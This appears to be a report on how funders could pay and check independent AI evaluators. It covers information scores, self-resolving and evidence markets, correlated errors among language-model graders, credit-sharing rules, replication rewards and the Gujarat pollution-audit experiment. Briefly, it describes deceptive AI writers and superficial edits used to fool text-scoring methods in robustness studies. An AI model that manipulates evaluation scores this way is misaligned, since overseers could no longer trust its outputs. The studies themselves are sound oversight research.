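Most evaluators write reports, which are harder to compare than positive and negative results. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, show a language model pairs of texts, only some of which describe the same source, and ask whether each pair does. The score is the share of matching pairs the model recognises, plus the share of mismatched pairs it recognises, minus one. If it recognises 90% of the matching pairs and 80% of the mismatched ones, the score is 0.7. Texts vague enough to describe anything score about zero.

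The theory is that rewording what you already know about a source can't add information about it. If an evaluator distorts her report, it should therefore share less information with an honest report on the same model than her undistorted report would.

Robertson and Koyejo tested this on ten collections of translations, summaries and peer reviews, using about 30 ways of prompting an AI writer, some faithful and others lazy or deceptive. They measured how often a method scored a pair of faithful texts above a pair containing a bad one. Guessing would give 50%, and their method averaged 73%. When they asked the same language model to judge quality, it reached 66%, even though they gave it the source and averaged its verdicts over several comparisons.

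They then disguised some summaries with meaningless changes, such as switching letters between upper and lower case or adding strings of characters. Their method stayed between 71% and 76%, while the quality judge fell to between 54% and 67%. But the changes raised the information score slightly in all four cases, so a writer could still gain something by making them.

The method did worst on peer reviews, the task most like an AI evaluation, where it reached only 54%. Robertson and Koyejo also didn't test writers who deliberately fill their reports with details likely to appear in another report. An evaluator paid this way could pad her report with facts from the developer's own documentation, which would make it easy to match but no more useful.

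In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of methods on seven collections of text. They rewrote texts in ways that shouldn't earn a higher score, such as adding empty sentences or hedging or exaggerating every claim. Language models acting as judges agreed best with human ratings but were easy to manipulate. The information-based methods were much harder to manipulate, and a new one that compares texts statement by statement was the most robust overall.

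A method passed if its scores didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, so a very noisy method could pass by luck. Xu and colleagues guard against this by also checking that scores fall when they remove real content. Their results are a good reason not to pay evaluators according to a language model's ratings of their reports. They are weaker evidence that information scores could withstand manipulation by someone with $40,000 at stake, because the rewrites followed fixed procedures.

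If the evaluator is itself an AI system, a funder can compare it with repeated runs of itself. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) proposes taking the evaluator's first answer and counting the additional runs needed to get that answer again, first on the same task and then on other random tasks. If the answer repeats on the first additional run for the same task but only on the fourth run for other tasks, one version of the payment is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. Over many trials, the average payment is exactly the amount of information the answers contain about the task.

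Measuring how far two runs agree would underestimate how much information an answer contains about the truth. If a system is right 90% of the time about a fair coin toss, its answer contains 0.53 bits about the toss but only 0.32 bits about its answer on another run. High information also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a system that called every safe model dangerous and every dangerous model safe would score as well as one that was always right.

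### Payment by a later forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues compare each evaluator with someone who knows more than she does. In their self-resolving market, people forecast one at a time, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. The organiser then treats the final forecast as a stand-in for the truth and pays each earlier forecaster according to how much she improved on the forecast before hers.

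If the final forecast is r, someone who moved the forecast from p to q receives

r log₂(q/p) + (1 − r) log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)],

multiplied by the price per bit. This is the market scoring rule with r in place of the outcome. An evaluator who moves the forecast from 0.20 to 0.53 at $158,000 per bit would receive $119,000 if the final forecast were 0.70 and lose $87,000 if it were 0.10. She makes money as long as it is above about 0.35.

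An honest evaluator expects later forecasts to equal her own on average. But the final forecaster has seen her report, so the evaluator might exaggerate to pull the final forecast towards certainty, where the payments are larger. If her report were hidden from the final forecaster, she would instead be tempted to stay close to the prior.

The solution is to make sure that enough new evidence arrives after her report to drown out her influence. The last k forecasters get a flat fee, so that everyone whose pay depends on the final forecast has at least k people after her. Srinivasan and colleagues prove a limit on how far she can then expect to shift the final forecast. For the novice test, the limit is

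2.22 × 0.707^k.

Getting it below one percentage point takes 16 more independent tests, which would cost $640,000 at $40,000 each. Sixteen tests guarantee this even in the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice, but few claims about AI get even a handful of independent tests.

The flat fee also weakens the incentive to do the work. If the market has a 5% chance of ending after each forecast, it will have 20 forecasts on average. With k at 16, each forecaster has only a 44% chance that her pay will depend on her report. The funder would have to more than double the price per bit to make up for this.

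One advantage over ordinary peer prediction is that people who all repeat the prior earn nothing. But the proof assumes that forecasters are fully rational, start with the same prior and have evidence that is independent given the truth. If they all use the same flawed set of questions, the final forecast will include the errors in that set.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the design as a form of peer prediction and is sceptical of the simpler idea of settling an ordinary market at its own final price. Such a market would be a bubble, because nothing outside it would determine a contract's value. One market on whether studies would replicate paid out this way after the replications took too long, and its prices correctly predicted whether about 75% of the findings would replicate. But the traders had expected the real results to settle their bets,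 so the market's accuracy doesn't show that the idea works.

### Evidence markets

The designs so far use people's reports in place of the truth. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the evidence itself. Its main example is a market on which of several AI models is best at a task. Traders can bet on a model, submit test questions with answers, or both. The market closes when it has collected a set number of questions, and the models' results on those questions decide the winner.

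To encourage people to submit questions, Hossain and colleagues change Hanson's automated trader so that the sponsor's amount b, which they call β, falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader who changes the probability of the eventual winner from p to q, and whose evidence lowers β from β₀ to β₁, receives

β₁ ln q − β₀ ln p.

Suppose there are two models, each with a probability of one half, and someone submits questions that lower β from $100,000 to $90,000. If she leaves the probabilities alone, she receives $10,000 × ln 2, or about $6,900, whichever model wins. The lack of risk should appeal to evaluators who can't afford the losses scoring rules can impose. If one model already had a probability of 95%, the same questions would earn her only about $2,000 on average, because less would be left to learn. The sponsor can lose at most $69,000 in total, as in an ordinary market with β fixed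 at $100,000.

#### Settling the market with the evidence

If an outside event settles the market, a trader always does best by submitting all her evidence and reporting her true belief. Getting traders to do this is harder when the questions they submit settle the market, because a trader can help the model she has bet on by holding back questions it gets wrong.

Hossain and colleagues limit this by choosing the winner in a lottery. If model i answers a share θᵢ of the questions correctly, its chance of winning is proportional to exp(θᵢ/τ), where τ is a temperature set by the organiser. A higher temperature makes the lottery more even, so each question has less effect on who wins. They prove that holding back evidence can change a trader's estimates of the models' chances of winning by at most her share of the K questions divided by τ, in total across all models. If τ is high enough, she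 can therefore gain very little by holding anything back, which is what they mean by approximate truthfulness.

This guarantee is expensive. Suppose one model answers 80% of the questions correctly and the other 60%, β starts at $100,000, and a trader holds 5% of the questions.

| Temperature | Chance that the better model wins | Guaranteed limit on the gain from withholding | Average profit from knowing both scores |
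|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | $1.7 million | $32,800 |
| 1 | 55% | $35,000 | $500 |
| 21 | 50.2% | $1,000 | $1 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the guarantee is useless because the limit is far more than the sponsor could ever pay. At 21, the guarantee is reasonable, but the lottery is nearly a coin toss and nobody can make money by knowing which model is better. These limits are worst cases, and the real temptation is probably much smaller. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organiser can ignore the lottery's result and look at the questions directly. That is a fair answer if the aim is to collect questions, but ignoring the result removes most of the reason to have traders bet.

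The guarantee also depends on how many questions the trader holds, including those she doesn't submit. Suppose she uses a language model to write 1,000 questions and submits only the 50 that favour her bet. If K is 1,000, she could have as much influence as the theorem allows anyone with a full set.

Giving every question equal weight works for comparing general ability but not for finding rare flaws. If 999 tests find no deception and one finds a clear case, the pooled evidence is 99.9% in the model's favour, even though that one case may be all a regulator needs to know.

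#### Checking the questions

The proof covers only traders who withhold evidence, so someone else has to stop them from submitting bad evidence. One proposed measure of a question's quality is the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right. With ten models, a question that only one answers correctly scores 9, and a question that all or none answer correctly scores zero. This rewards questions that separate the models, but it could also reward mistakes. A question with a wrong answer key also scores 9 if one model happens to make the same error. The corrections to FrontierMath showed that errors of this kind are common enough to matter.

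Hossain and colleagues argue that peer prediction can't solve this because the people checking the questions may also be trading. Someone who has already bet would approve only the questions that help her, and someone who plans to bet later would reject everything, since accepted evidence reduces what she can win.

Hossain and colleagues would use a language model as the judge. Anyone who disagrees with its decision can put down a deposit and write a counter-argument, and the model then decides again. Challengers who get the decision changed receive their deposit back with a small reward, and the others lose it. The researchers admit that the judge remains a single point of failure. The judge would also have a conflict of interest if its developer's own models were in the comparison.

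When an outside event settles the market, one proposal is to measure the quality of evidence by how far it moves the beliefs of the judge, a language model. This again pays evaluators for changing beliefs, so an evaluator could gain by exaggerating if the judge believed her.

#### Evidence that costs nothing

Hossain and colleagues assume that traders already have their evidence and paid nothing for it. They list the cost of producing evidence as an open problem. This is the most important gap for independent evaluators, whose main difficulty is paying for the work. Hossain and colleagues also haven't tested the market in an experiment.

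In a market between two models with β starting at $100,000, payments for evidence can't total more than $69,000 on average, however many people contribute. That would cover one $40,000 test but not two. To pay for twenty, the sponsor would have to start β at at least about $1.15 million, and even that is enough only if the models stay evenly matched. An evaluator can't be sure of this when she decides whether to begin a test, because other people's questions may have made the answer obvious by the time she finishes.

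The design is more promising for people who have already written questions for their own use, such as a company that tests models before buying one. They have little reason to share those questions now, but even a small payment might persuade them.

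## Evaluations that repeat or depend on one another

When several evaluators investigate the same claim, a funder has to work out how much each added. Ten reports that agree may be far stronger evidence than one, or hardly stronger at all, depending on whether all ten evaluators could have made the same mistake.

### How evaluators come to share errors

Evaluators often use the same questions. If five of them run FrontierMath and its answer key is wrong on some problem, all five will mark a correct answer as a mistake. They may also use the same AI model as a grader, and then they will all make the same kinds of grading errors, even if they wrote their own questions.

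Other shared errors come from the developer. If it lets every evaluator test a model only with its safeguards switched on, none of them will learn what the model does once someone gets past the safeguards, however different their methods are. If they all rely on the developer's records of how its staff used the model, an incident missing from those records will probably be missing from every report. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all depend on OpenAI for access, so their separate reports could have the same gaps. Evaluators can't fix this by changing their questions or their grader, because only the developer can widen their access.

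### Nine graders worth about two

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A model used as a grader also overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The study covers AI models that answer or grade questions, so it doesn't measure how much shared access matters.

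If n graders' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth roughly

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2. More graders of this kind wouldn't help much, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. With independent errors, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

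Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and chose a third of the items from those people disagreed on most. On some of these items, the models may have agreed on a reasonable answer that most people rejected. However, the panel was also worth between 2.0 and 2.5 graders on three other datasets.

Newer models may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better response in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. A panel of ten weaker graders was equivalent to 3.75 independent graders on the same pairs, but its majority vote was right only 60% of the time, compared with 93% for the three leading models.

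Wrong labels in the dataset could explain much of the 0.56 correlation. If 4% of the pairs were mislabeled and each grader also made independent mistakes on 4% of pairs, the graders would usually be marked wrong together on the mislabeled pairs. Their measured errors would then have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real mistakes were unrelated. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation for the second dataset, where the three models were right 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60, because about a quarter of its labels would have to be wrong.

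Forecasts from different language models can also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. A funder who asks three such models for a prior gets little more information than from asking one.

### A second novice test

One run of the novice test removes an average of 0.253 bits of the audience's 0.722 bits of uncertainty. If a second evaluator copies the first result, or runs a test that always makes the same errors as the first, the total stays at 0.253 bits.

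If the second evaluator's errors are independent of the first's, both results are positive 19% of the time, which raises the probability of the claim to 84%. They disagree 29% of the time, which leaves it at 12%, and both are negative 51% of the time, which lowers it to 0.4%. On average, 0.302 bits of uncertainty remain, so the two tests together remove 0.420 bits. The second evaluator's marginal contribution, or what she adds to the evaluations already available, is 0.167 bits. This is smaller than the first evaluator's contribution because each result provides 0.087 bits of information about the other.

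Most pairs of real evaluations probably fall somewhere between these cases.

| Correlation between errors | Probability after two positives | Information added by the second test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 0.167 bits |
| 0.21 | 74% | 0.112 bits |
| 0.56 | 62% | 0.051 bits |
| 1 | 53% | nothing |

When two tests have a correlation of 0.56, the second adds less than a third of what an independent test would. People who assumed the tests were independent would also be far too alarmed if both came back positive.

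### Substitutes and complements

Two evaluations are informational substitutes if each is less useful once the audience has the other, and complements if each is more useful. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines usefulness by how much the evaluations improve a particular decision, so the same pair can be substitutes for one audience and complements for another.

For a developer considering a $3 million safeguard against a $10 million loss, the first novice test is worth $0.78 million and an independent second one adds only $0.26 million, so the tests are substitutes. If the safeguard costs $6 million, neither test is worth anything alone, because one positive result isn't enough to justify buying it. Together the tests are worth $0.46 million, because two positive results would justify it.

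Some findings are complements even when their value is measured in bits. Suppose a model has two versions, exactly one of which has a dangerous flaw, and a hospital uses one of them. One evaluator discovers which version has the flaw, and another discovers which version the hospital uses. If both questions started at even odds, either finding alone leaves a 50% chance that the hospital uses the flawed version. Together, the findings show whether it does, which provides one bit of information.

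### Three ways to divide the reward

A funder could pay each evaluator what her report adds to those that arrived before it, as Hanson's prediction market does. It could instead pay her what the audience would lose if her report alone disappeared, a rule called leave-one-out. Or it could pay her the Shapley value, which is the average of what her report would add over every order in which the reports could have arrived. With two evaluators, that is the average of what she would earn by coming first and by coming second.

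| Bits credited to the two evaluators | Copies | Independent tests | Findings about the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0.253 and 0 | 0.253 and 0.167 | 0 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0.167 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 0.127 each | 0.210 each | 0.5 each |
| What the audience learns | 0.253 | 0.420 | 1 |

Payments by order of arrival or Shapley value always add up to exactly the value of what the audience has learned. Leave-one-out can pay twice that total for complementary evaluations, and it pays nothing for two identical ones. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) raise the problem of zero payment in *A Marketplace for Data*, using two sellers with identical data. Under leave-one-out, someone could also eliminate an evaluator's pay by copying her published work.

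But leave-one-out discourages unnecessary work better than the Shapley value does. Suppose one bit of information is worth $158,000 to the funder and the novice test costs $30,000 to run. A second independent test would add only $26,000 worth of information, which is less than it costs, so nobody should run it. Leave-one-out and order of arrival would both pay the second evaluator $26,000, so she would not run the test. The Shapley value would pay her $33,000, so she would. It would also pay her $20,000 for copying the first result.

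#### One evaluation under several names

An evaluator could also submit the same work more than once. Under order of arrival she gains nothing, because the later copies add no information, but under the Shapley value her credit rises. Agarwal and colleagues show that if two sellers have identical data and one submits a second copy, her share rises from a half to two-thirds. With two independent novice tests, an evaluator who submitted hers twice would raise her credit from 0.210 to 0.225 bits, and many copies would bring it close to 0.253. The other evaluator's credit would fall by the same amount.

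Contributors can also earn more by splitting their work across several names. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) give the example of two contributors whose work is valuable only in combination, so the Shapley value gives each of them half the payment. If one of them splits her part into two essential pieces and submits them under separate names, each of the three names gets a third, and she collects two-thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can pay every name its exact Shapley value and also prevent this.

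Their remedy is to group near-identical submissions and pay each group as one contributor. In a simulated data market using the Shapley value, people who submitted duplicates earned 1.74 times their honest share without grouping and 0.96 times with it. Grouping by similarity doesn't catch someone who splits her work into pieces that look different, so the funder also needs to know who is behind each name. This should be fairly easy in AI evaluation, where most of the work comes from a few well-known organisations, and the funder could treat each one as a single contributor.

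Another option is the Banzhaf value, which *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lists among the rules that resist copying. It averages an evaluator's contribution over every possible group of the others, weighting each group equally. Two evaluators with identical tests would again get 0.127 bits each. If one submitted a second copy, she would gain nothing, because her total would stay at 0.127 bits, but the other's would fall to 0.063.

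#### The race to be first

Crediting evaluators in order of arrival can reward speed at the expense of accuracy. Suppose an evaluator could finish before her rival by cutting corners, so that her test catches 85% of the models that help novices instead of 90%. She would get credit for 0.215 bits if she came first with the worse test, but 0.167 if she came second with the better one. The audience would learn less from the two reports, 0.393 bits instead of 0.420.

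The Shapley value gives evaluators no reason to race, but it rewards copying. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to combine the two approaches by letting some contributors take precedence over others. A funder could average only over the orders in which an original report comes before any report that reused it. A copier would then earn nothing, while two evaluators who worked independently would still get 0.210 bits each, whoever published first.

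This is probably the best of the rules for a small field, but the funder has to know who copied whom. Burnat and Davidson point out that the method doesn't check contributors' claims about copying. An evaluator could prove that she hadn't copied by depositing her results under seal before anyone else published. The funder would also have to limit how many evaluators it invited, because under this rule it would still pay for independent tests that aren't worth their cost.

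### When evaluators publish early and when they wait

An evaluator with a finding also has to decide when to reveal it. Chen and Waggoner study this decision in a prediction market where traders already have their information and can trade more than once. They prove that all traders reveal their information as early as possible if their pieces of information are substitutes, and wait as long as possible if they are complements.

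Suppose Alice and Bob have each run the novice test, and Alice can trade both before and after Bob. If she trades on her result immediately, she earns 0.253 bits on average. If she waits until Bob has revealed his result, she earns only 0.167, so she trades first. Chen and Waggoner show that under the logarithmic rule, results are always substitutes if their errors are independent given the truth.

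Now suppose Alice knows which version of the model has the flaw and Bob knows which version the hospital uses, and that each was 60% likely to be version 1. Alice earns only 0.03 bits if she trades first, but 0.97 if she waits for Bob. Bob would also like to wait, but he has only one chance to trade. If both could keep trading until a deadline, each would wait as long as possible, and the hospital would go without the warning.

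Alice can profit from waiting only if she can work out Bob's finding from the price. If both questions had started at exactly even odds, his finding wouldn't have moved the price, and the price would never have reflected the answer. A sponsor could solve this by requiring a written report with each trade. For complementary investigations, paying the evaluators as a team would be even simpler.

The scoring rule also affects when evaluators want to report. Suppose a claim is 90% likely and two independent tests are each right 80% of the time. Under the quadratic rule, the first result is worth 0.015 and the second 0.019, so both evaluators would rather go second. This is because it takes two contrary results to overturn such a strong prior. If the sponsor wants early reports, this is a reason to prefer the logarithmic rule. Evaluators might also bluff, which is worse than waiting. *The Structure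 of Signals* (2012) describes markets in which traders can profit by bluffing when their pieces of information are unrelated to each other until someone knows the outcome.

These results don't imply that evaluators will start work early. An evaluator who expects to come second, with a test that is a substitute for the first, has less reason to run it.

Substitutes do make it easier for a funder to choose which evaluations to buy. A funder that can afford five can pick the most valuable one, then the one that adds the most to it, and so on. This method achieves at least 63% of the best possible value when the evaluations are substitutes, but it can fail completely when they are complements, as with the two findings about the hospital, neither of which looks worth buying alone.

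### What a repeat is worth

Repeating an evaluation is worth little if the audience trusts the first result, and much more if it doesn't. The table shows the value of repeating the novice test once the first result is known, when the repeat's errors are independent of the first test's. In the last row, the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that the first evaluator never ran the test and simply reported no problem.

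| First result | Expected information from a repeat | Value if the safeguard costs $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, trusted | 0.398 bits | $0.76 million |
| Negative, trusted | 0.048 bits | nothing |
| Negative, doubted | 0.184 bits | $0.31 million |

Repeating a test after a positive result is expected to provide more information than the original test did, because the first result left the audience so unsure. After a negative result that the audience doubted, a positive repeat would raise the probability to 41%, which is enough to make the developer buy the safeguard, but after a trusted negative result it would raise the probability to only 12%, which isn't enough.

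A funder should repeat evaluations selectively, starting with alarming results that could trigger an expensive response and reassuring results from evaluators who had something to gain by reassuring people.

### Why paying for novelty discourages checking

A funder that pays only for the first report on each claim pays nothing for these repeats. Journals create a milder form of this problem by preferring new findings. To counter this preference, *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) suggests that journals publish short summaries of the replication evidence for influential studies, and that researchers cite replications alongside the originals.

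*You Can't Publish Replication Studies (and How to Anyways)* (2019) recommends adding something new to a replication to get it published. This may be good career advice, but it makes checking more expensive. It can also make a disagreement with the original result harder to interpret, because the new element might have caused it.

Paying only for repeats that contradict the original would be worse, because it would have the same faults as an unchecked bounty. Someone could skip the test, report the opposite of the first result, and collect the reward every time. After a positive novice test, confirming repeats would earn nothing, although they provide more than 40% of the expected information.

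### What a replication reward would have to measure

A separate reward for replication should depend on how much doubt there was about the original result beforehand. Because the original evaluator has reason to understate that doubt and the person hoping to repeat the work has reason to overstate it, the funder could ask outside forecasters to estimate it, then fix the payment before the replication begins. The funder should pay the same amount whatever the result, but would still have to inspect the records to confirm that the replicator did the work.

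The reward should also depend on whether the repeat addresses the reason people doubt the first result. If they suspect that the first evaluator never ran her test, running it with the same questions and grader is a good check. If they suspect that the answer key is wrong, the repeat needs new questions.

The repeat must also be large enough to reveal a mistake. *Replication studies considered harmful* (2018) recommends working out beforehand the range of results that would be consistent with the original, and warns that small studies are trivial to replicate. Suppose a model completed a task in 12 of 20 attempts, or 60%. Chance alone could easily produce anything from about 30% to 90% in another 20 attempts, so almost any result would count as a successful replication. With 500 attempts in each study, the range would be about 54% to 66%.

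*The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) objects to such pass-or-fail verdicts altogether, and values replication for estimating the size of an effect and how much it varies between settings. A funder could apply this by paying for the precision a repeat adds. The first study alone gives an estimate of 60%, give or take 21 points. If the second 20 attempts produced 9 successes, the combined estimate would be 53%, give or take 15 points. The margin would shrink by about the same amount if the repeat produced 15 successes, so the evaluator would gain nothing by favouring either result.

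## Evaluator quality and the choice of who pays

Funders can't afford to repeat every evaluation, so they need to know which evaluators to trust. An evaluator needs to be skilled at elicitation, which means getting a system to show what it can do. She also needs to draw sound conclusions from her results. Her probabilities should be calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the claims she considers 20% likely turn out to be true. And she has to report what she found even if the developer or her funder won't like it.

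An evaluator can have some of these qualities and lack others. Someone who always repeats an accurate prior is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about the model. Someone else might be very good at breaking safeguards but exaggerate how easily an ordinary user could break them.

### What a track record reveals

Calibration is the easiest quality to see in a track record, because anyone can compare an evaluator's past probabilities with what happened. Outsiders can also check her reasoning before the outcome is known, as long as she publishes her data. They can detect weak elicitation only if someone else gets better performance from the same model, as DeepSeek did on SWE-bench Verified with a different scaffold from Brand and Denain's.

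Even for calibration, it takes a lot of settled claims to tell two evaluators apart. Suppose they assess the same claims, and one has an average quadratic score 0.05 better than the other's. That is a large difference, almost as large as the 0.056 that separates someone who runs the novice test from someone who repeats the prior. But luck affects every score. If the difference between the two evaluators has a standard deviation of 0.25 from one claim to the next, its average over n claims has a standard error of 0.25/√n. For a gap of 0.05 to be significant at the 95% level, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, so the funder needs

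n = (1.96 × 0.25 / 0.05)² ≈ 96 settled claims.

Even with 96 claims, the funder has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because random variation will make the measured gap smaller than 0.05 half the time. For an 80% chance, the funder needs about 196 claims.

| True gap in average score | Claims for an even chance of detecting it | Claims for an 80% chance | Years for an 80% chance, at 12 claims a year |
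|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96 | 196 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 24 | 49 | 4 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 12 | 1 |

Twelve claims a year is probably an overestimate. Apollo Research will assess four claims during its four months at OpenAI, so it would reach 12 if it did three such assessments a year and someone eventually settled every claim. After 16 years, its staff and methods would have changed so much that the early results would be weak evidence about its current work. Claims about the same model also tend to be right or wrong together. If the score differences on ten claims in one report have a correlation of 0.1, the ten provide about as much evidence as five independent claims.

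A track record can therefore expose a terrible evaluator within a year or so, but it can't rank several good ones.

An evaluator's average score is even less useful for judging his candour. Suppose he runs the novice test properly but reports half of his positive results as negative. His average score would be only 0.042 worse than an honest evaluator's, and the funder would need about 110 settled claims for an even chance of noticing. But about a fifth of his negative reports would hide positive results. An inspector who checked ten of his negative reports against his records would have a 90% chance of finding at least one hidden positive.

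This works only if the evaluator kept honest records. If the evaluator might have invented them, someone has to do a back-check, which means independently repeating a randomly chosen part of the work. The best evidence on back-checks comes from pollution audits in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could ban those who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

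Plants paid about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost about $800 to conduct at a typical textile plant. Some auditors evidently saved money by not taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

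- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of $900 from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the 20% chance but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

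Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check soot and dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

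Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for soot and dust, while the back-checks found 59% of them above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths, but auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

Audit firms that worked under both systems seem to have reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that it did more than attract honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the two years, firms that did so were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The evidence is weaker when Duflo and colleagues compare the same firms' readings with the back-checks. The improvement is then 0.15 standard deviations, which chance could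 plausibly explain (p = 0.12).

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, which was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened to close, or cut off the power to, more than 70% of plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but less than 10% of those that were only slightly over. The size of the average reduction is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it.

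Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that results might weaken over time if the people doing back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

#### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got the first three changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately, and some would make little sense alone. An auditor who got a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with back-checks.

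The accuracy bonus started a year later than the rest, which provides some evidence of its effect. When the bonus began, reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with plants in the old one. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but no randomly chosen group went without it, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the rise.

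Back-checks may also work by themselves. After the colleges began their surprise checks under the old system, recently checked auditors reported more accurately at other old-system plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

### Financial auditing and credit ratings

Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own credit ratings, which creates a similar conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of its effects. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one rating agency's judgements of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by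 investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

These studies didn't assign payers at random, so companies that bring in more business might also differ in other ways. Still, the results are consistent with those of the Gujarat experiment.

The best-known conflict of interest in financial auditing is that of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, the firm ignored signs of fraud. The case is a warning about evaluators that have other business with a developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Even if such an evaluator refused any fee for an evaluation, it could lose that other business by publishing a bad result.

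American reforms after such scandals mostly let clients keep choosing their auditors. A 2002 law created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services those auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law didn't require it. In 2008 the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect payment upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee until it saw a rating it liked, but the issuer could still go to another agency next time.

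A common reply is that evaluators protect their reputations, because nobody will pay for reports they don't trust. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence for this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also expect reputation to matter more in a market with only a few large firms. But the rating agencies and big accounting firms were few and well known, and their reputations didn't keep them reliably honest. Reputation may work better for METR, because its donors want accurate reports and don't sell AI models, but they will struggle to judge METR's accuracy from a short track record.

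### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the same firms reported differently under different terms, so a funder that wants honest evaluations should look at an evaluator's incentives as well as her character. The funder also has to pay enough to cover the work, since an evaluator who receives $20,000 for a test that costs $40,000 will cut corners or need money from someone else.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Auditors in Gujarat often reported false readings, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this on a similar scale. The greater danger in AI is that a developer narrows what an evaluator can investigate, and a back-check of the evaluator's work wouldn't detect that.

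Random assignment is also harder when evaluators are scarce. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. AI evaluators are few and specialised, so a random draw could send experts in AI deception to run a biology test. A funder could draw at random from the evaluators qualified for a particular test, but many tests might have only one or two.

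The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluations is access. A plant in Gujarat that refused to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas AI developers mostly admit evaluators voluntarily. Paying evaluators from a central pool would therefore remove a developer's control over the fee but not over access.

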